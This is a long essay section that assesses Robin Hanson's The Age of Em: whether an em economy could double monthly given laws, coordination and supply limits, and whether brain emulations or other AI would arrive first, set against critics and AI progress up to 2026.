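However, Erdil and Besiroglu consider growth of 30% a year. If each new unit of capital is delayed by a year, capital must be 1.3 times as productive to sustain that rate, compared with 4,096 times as productive to sustain monthly doubling. Ordinary paperwork that would hardly affect their scenario would therefore make Hanson's impossible, even if no government were trying to slow growth.

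Hanson expects competition between places to solve this problem. In *Flexible Law Wins*, he agrees that a new growth mode would soon conflict with many existing laws, but predicts that it will first grow large where new ventures can simply go ahead, or can get lasting changes from a few decision makers. The incentive would be very strong, because a city with 0.1% of world output that doubled monthly would match the rest of the world in ten months. But long before then it would need more ore, fuel and machinery than it could produce itself, and its suppliers might still be doubling every 15 years. Other governments would also have strong reasons to withhold supplies from a city that was about to dominate them.

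A broader objection is that new technology may not lead to better rules. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a forum post about an essay by that economist, agrees with him that better technology alone is not enough to remove the policy bottlenecks that hold back growth.

### Coordination at a thousand times human speed

Even with friendly laws, firms in a growing economy have to coordinate their plans. A chip plant can't run until suppliers have agreed to provide its power, water and machines, and each supplier depends on others. In an economy that doubles monthly, permits, contracts, planning and trade would all have to speed up together, because the slowest would hold back the rest.

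Few reviewers raise this objection. Caplan discusses regulation and scarcity, but not how firms would coordinate their plans. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg thinks the economy would probably grow radically, and he mentions what might make change slow only as a question worth studying. Hanson's *Age of Em Criticism* reports a more general doubt from Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times*, who notes that not everyone will accept that current economic and social theories would still hold.

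Elias Hakansson, commenting at Econlib (2016), defends monthly doubling by arguing that em politics, communication and organisation would also run about 1,000 times faster. He has a point about anything that consists of thinking and talking, because em lawyers and planners would have more subjective time to deal with each doubling than human ones have now.

But this helps only with the thinking part of a project. Suppose a factory takes 360 days: 270 for design, negotiation and permits, and 90 for making parts, moving them and assembling them. If ems do the first part 1,000 times faster, that part takes about six and a half hours, but the whole project still takes just over 90 days. If a human council has to approve the plans, the ems also have to wait for its next meeting.

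Distance is a bigger problem for fast minds. A signal takes about 0.2 seconds to travel through optical fibre to the other side of the world and back, which is more than three minutes to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. A container ship takes about a month to sail from Shanghai to Rotterdam, during which the economy would double. A reader of Hanson's post *Em City By Combo Auction* suggests that such delays would make distant communities more self-sufficient. Firms would have to wait what feels like a long time between winning a contract and delivering the work, and predict further ahead what their customers will want.

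Hanson has several answers to these problems. Managers can run faster than their staff and so keep track of more people, and a firm can speed up the ems working on a late part of a project. One em can plan a job and then split into copies that remember the plan and carry it out. Clans of copies from the same original would be legally liable for their members and hold large stakes in the firms they work for, which should make agreements easier to trust. Most ems would live in a few dense cities, where typical ems could meet virtually without noticeable delay.

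Nobody can test fast managers or copy clans before ems exist. Splitting a planner into identical workers is the most convincing of these ideas, because the copies would start with the same knowledge and aims, though they would diverge as they worked. Trust could be easier within a clan, but much of an economy's coordination takes place between groups with conflicting interests.

City land is a good example of such conflict. Hanson writes in *City By Combo Auction* that local zoning boards often serve local interests but fail to coordinate with distant boards for the good of the whole city. His remedy is a combinatorial auction, in which people bid on packages of items instead of one item at a time. A bid for space in an em city could specify its volume and shape, its power and cooling, the vibration allowed from neighbours, and how long the arrangement should last. The auction would choose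 a set of bids that fit together.

Governments have used auctions of this kind to sell radio spectrum, but no city has used one to allocate all its land and utilities. Finding the best combination of bids also becomes very hard as the number of bids grows, and a city that doubled monthly would have to do this repeatedly. Hanson says he despairs of today's comfortable cities adopting the system and hopes that places competing to host the first ems would be more willing. He also writes that rapid em growth will require "huge rapid changes in economic organization", along with new legal and political institutions. His solution to the coordination problem therefore depends on reforms that existing cities have not managed to make, and governments that still work at human speed would have to start them.

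Dense cities would solve the communication problem better than the transport problem. Ems a few kilometres apart could talk almost as easily as people in the same room, and short supply routes would save weeks of shipping. But Hanson places mining, harvesting and much of manufacturing outside the city centres, and metals and fuels must come from where the deposits are. The faster a city grew, the further away its supplies of these would have to come from.

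## Whether other forms of AI would arrive before ems

The objections about factories, laws and coordination all assume that ems exist. Other critics doubt that an em economy would start or last. Some expect de novo AI to arrive before anyone can copy a brain, which would leave firms with little use for ems. Others accept that ems might come first but expect them to build de novo AI within hours. Hanson answers both groups with the same estimate of how slowly AI research advances.

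### Centuries for AI, one century for ems

Hanson bases his estimate of "two to four centuries" for other forms of AI on conversations with experienced AI researchers. When he met them, he asked how far their own field had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At a constant pace, reaching human level would take between 20/0.10 = 200 and 20/0.05 = 400 years in total. He expects ems in roughly one century, once scanners, models of brain cells and computers are all good enough. He cares more about the order than the dates, and writes that ems would still come first even if they took many centuries.

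Surveys of AI researchers gave much earlier dates, usually 40 or 50 years away. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson discounts these estimates because he thinks people neglect messy details and so are overconfident about abstract, distant events. In one survey, respondents expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything.

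Hanson also argues that AI advances in many small steps. If a single discovery could produce human-level AI, there would be a 1-in-200 chance of it happening next year even if the average wait were 200 years. But if progress is gradual, a field that took decades to get halfway will almost certainly not finish in the next five years. As evidence, he points out that no field's citations are concentrated in a handful of papers, and that earlier AI booms began with equally impressive demonstrations. This is a reasonable argument against a sudden leap but a weaker one against fast progress, since many small steps can happen quickly if people put far more money and computing power into them.

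Hanson's expectation that ems would arrive first assumes that human-level intelligence is hard to understand because it needs complex systems. Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book in 2016, identified this as one of the most uncertain assumptions. If intelligence turned out to be simpler, people could build it without copying a brain.

### The case against ems coming first

Scott Alexander makes the fullest case in his *Book Review*. He accuses Hanson of applying different standards to AI and brain emulation. To forecast AI, Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of informal conversations. To forecast brain emulation, he cited a few hopeful articles by futurists and, as far as Alexander can tell, did not ask a single neuroscientist when it might work.

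A constant pace is also an odd assumption for a field that keeps attracting more money. Hanson defends it by arguing that progress usually grows much less than proportionally with research funding. Alexander found that the study Hanson cites relates government spending on agricultural research to crop productivity. It did not cover other fields or private funding, which Alexander says usually has much larger effects.

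Alexander next argues from the history of engineering. People built cars without imitating muscle, and power stations without imitating how cells burn sugar. The Wright brothers took inspiration from birds, but their aeroplane did not flap its wings. He argues that copying biology is hard, as attempts at brain emulation had already shown. The nematode worm has only a few hundred neurons, yet in 2016 the developers of OpenWorm, the leading attempt to simulate one, were still reluctant to claim that it behaved much like a real worm. A $1.3 billion project to simulate part of a rat brain had famously failed.

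Hanson could reply that copying a program with an emulator doesn't require understanding it, so the comparison with cars and aeroplanes does not hold. The physicist Richard Jones attacks that reply in a passage that Hanson reprints in *Age of Em Criticism*. Engineers design computer chips so that only ones and zeros matter, which lets an emulator ignore the exact voltages. Jones argues that evolution gave the brain no such "digital abstraction layer", so a working copy would have to model the brain's development and its capacity to change, accurately down to the molecules. Hanson answers that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains, and that he would rather trust them than a physicist's general scepticism. That is partly fair, but experts can recognise a design principle long before they know which details a copy can leave out.

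Calum Chace, who writes about the future of AI, thought it dogmatic to insist that AI would produce little of interest before uploading. In *Chace on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that guessing uploading will come first is no more dogmatic than guessing the reverse. Chace also expected a series of rough approximations before anyone made a faithful copy. Hanson agreed, but said that rough copies would be far less useful in most jobs, just as a person on recreational drugs is a very good emulation of a normal human but a poor employee.

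If an emulation is worth little until it is nearly perfect, its developers have little to sell along the way. This is a problem for Hanson's assumption that ems will arrive before other forms of AI, because a mediocre AI system can earn money by doing a few tasks well, and that income pays for the next system.

### Where Hanson answers on timing

*Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's direct reply to Alexander, barely addresses timing. Hanson notes with some satisfaction that Alexander accepts nearly everything the book says about what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change. He calls the likelihood of that scenario an "auxiliary" topic on which he claims less expertise, and turns to the value of em lives.

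Alexander and Hanson also disagree about how much of human nature ems would keep, though this doesn't affect whether ems come first. Alexander feared that employers would edit ems until they thought only about work, making them cogs in an economy that serves nobody. Hanson replies that breaks, wandering attention and even office politics make people more productive, so competition would preserve much of human nature. He adds that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, is the sort of person an em economy would copy.

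Hanson's answer on timing is spread over other posts. In the most ambitious of them, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he abandons most of the position that Alexander attacked. He now allows that computers may take over a majority of mental work before ems exist. But he argues that AI currently has an unfair advantage, because computer hardware keeps improving while human minds are stuck in brains. Ems would run on the same hardware as AI and "take back" many of the jobs people had lost. He expects brain software to remain better at some tasks for a long time because its parts are so well integrated, whereas engineers build software from separate modules that age badly.

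In that post he raises his estimate that the book will be a useful guide from 5% to 80%, and offers to bet on it at even odds. (He gives 5% as the book's unconditional figure, but the passage Alexander quotes has 10%.) However, he has also relaxed the test, so that the scenario would still be relevant if ems earned 10% of world income soon after they arrived. Such a world might have em cities and em clans, but ems would not have caused its growth. If AI had already taken over most work, labour would have stopped being scarce before the first em arrived.

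### Would ems build AI within hours?

The most common complaint from readers who found Hanson's book too tame was that, even if ems came first, de novo AI would follow so quickly that the em era would hardly matter. He replies in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, also on Overcoming Bias.

Hanson measures the remaining distance to human-level AI in doublings of the economy instead of years. If that distance is three centuries and the economy doubles every 15 years, 20 doublings remain. If ems arrive when AI is halfway there, ten doublings are left, and an em economy that doubles monthly would complete them in ten months. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those ten months as more than 800 years.

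In this calculation, Hanson assumes that AI progress keeps pace with the whole economy. He reasons that today's economy grows mainly through innovation, so one doubling of output represents a doubling of ability averaged over all sectors. Ems would speed up AI research, but they would speed up everything else as well.

Hanson's critics expect AI to advance faster than everything else. In the version he quotes, a million ems work on AI, each 100 times as good as an average researcher and running a million times as fast. Their combined effort is 10^6 × 100 × 10^6 / 10^3 = 10^11 times that of a thousand average human researchers, so they would do three centuries of that group's work in about a tenth of a second.

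Hanson's best answer concerns cost. A million ems at a million times human speed need as much hardware as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also denies that progress is proportional to effort. Where people have measured it, he says, it looks more like the square root of the number of researchers, so that doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many people. If research paid off in full proportion, countries that spent more on it should grow much faster, and they don't. (That comparison is weaker than it looks, because countries can also use one another's inventions.)

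The square-root rule slows AI research a great deal, but it does not by itself save the em era. Here is how long 150 years of progress would take under each rule, starting from the same thousand researchers and ignoring differences in talent:

| Ems working on AI (human-speed equivalents) | Progress proportional to effort | Progress as the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
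| 1 billion | 1.3 hours | 8 weeks |
| 1 trillion | 5 seconds | 1.7 days |

In Alexander's account of the book, the em population reaches the trillions within a few years. A billion researchers would then be at most a thousandth of the population, and even under the square-root rule they would finish in about two monthly doublings. To get ten doublings, Hanson also needs his claims that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research and that discoveries in one field depend on discoveries in others.

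He grants that ems might speed up AI research relative to other research, because researchers could inspect and alter a working brain model. He doubts that they would even double its relative speed, and if they did, five doublings of the economy would still be needed. He also notes that progress could take longer, because part of em growth comes from making more ems rather than from innovation. If that part is half, innovation that would otherwise take ten doublings would take twenty. But unless output grew faster than energy use, an em era that long would run out of sunlight before its successor arrived.

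The answer also depends on how quickly the rest of the economy can grow. If factories limit it to one doubling every ten months, and AI advances only in step with output, the ten remaining doublings would take more than eight years. But AI research needs computers far more than steel or new buildings, so fast-thinking ems could advance it even while factories grew slowly. Human-level AI might then arrive before the em economy had doubled even once. The physical objections to monthly doubling therefore also weaken Hanson's assumption that AI would advance only as fast as the rest of the economy.

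### AI and brain emulation in 2026

In 2012, Hanson published an estimate that AI researchers were covering 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level AI every 20 years. At that rate, they should have covered only another 4 to 7% by 2026.

AI systems can now complete software projects that would take a professional a full day, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete even larger jobs when the results are easy to check. It also reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human would need, doubled about every three and a half months in 2025.

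Forecasters mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Forecasters with the best records on world events underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. In March 2025, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype, but he now thinks he underestimated progress.

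The speed of these gains also counts against Hanson's assumption that AI only keeps pace with innovation in general. That assumption would require the wider economy to speed up too, but world output kept growing at about 3% a year while the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every few months. The two figures measure different things, however, and Redwood Research considers the measurement behind a further jump in early 2026 unreliable.

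The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had shortened their timelines slightly again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had also begun to use two further measures, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation.

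Hanson's forecast that human-level AI would take two to four centuries now looks badly wrong. Work in software and mathematics is unusually easy to check, so AI's progress there may not extend to other jobs. People still do most of the world's paid work, which is Hanson's preferred measure, and AI may take decades to learn the remaining jobs. But his method predicted only a few per cent of progress since 2012. That prediction has failed, and Alexander was right to distrust the method.

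Brain emulation has also advanced, though it started much further behind. Biologists published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues connected a model of 136 of them to a simulated body, which crawled in a zigzag towards food. In the same year, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues used this wiring to build a deliberately crude model, in which every neuron follows the same rule, and correctly predicted how several circuits for feeding and grooming respond. That is modest evidence against Jones's claim that a useful copy must be accurate down to the molecules, but the model is still far from emulating a fly that learns.

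Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large as that sample, and a human brain is more than a million times as large. Estimates for mapping one mouse brain with existing methods run to billions of dollars, largely because people have to correct the automatic tracing. At the same cost per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost trillions. An em economy would need to scan only a few people and could spread the expense over billions of copies, but somebody would first have to pay for the initial scan and years of failed attempts. A wiring diagram also doesn't include everything that a working model needs.

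Hanson's estimate that ems are about a century away could still be roughly right. Better AI may bring them sooner by automating the tracing of neurons, but that AI would then have arrived before ems.

### Growth without ems

De novo AI that could do every job would remove the labour limit just as ems would, since factories could make the computers and robots it runs on. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson likewise expects a transition within the next few centuries to an economy that doubles "every few months or faster". He thinks the most likely cause is AI, perhaps as ems but perhaps "in more alien forms".

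Hanson's historical argument carries over easily to other forms of AI because it never depended on ems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* treats this as a weakness, arguing that Hanson offers no rule for when such a trend applies and that one can only judge by working out what the new technology would do.

Ems have one advantage in the growth argument, because a good copy of a person could do any mental work that person could do, so ems would take on all mental work at once. Other AI may master some jobs years before others, leaving the "weak links" that Charles (Chad) Jones expects to slow growth. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), estimates that growth in American income per person, about 2% a year for the past 150 years, could eventually exceed 5% if AI removed nearly all weak links. At 5%, income doubles in 14 years. Anton Korinek, who like Jones now works for Anthropic,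 expects something much more abrupt. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports his warning that fully automated AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

An AI economy could also grow faster than an em economy, because AI need not spend computing power on modelling brain cells. Engineers can also redesign AI, whereas Hanson's ems are black boxes. But much of the income from AI would go to human owners, who might consume it, while ems living near subsistence would leave more to reinvest. None of these differences changes how long it takes to build a steel mill or a chip plant, so Binder's doubling time of 9 to 14 months with existing production methods applies to AI too.
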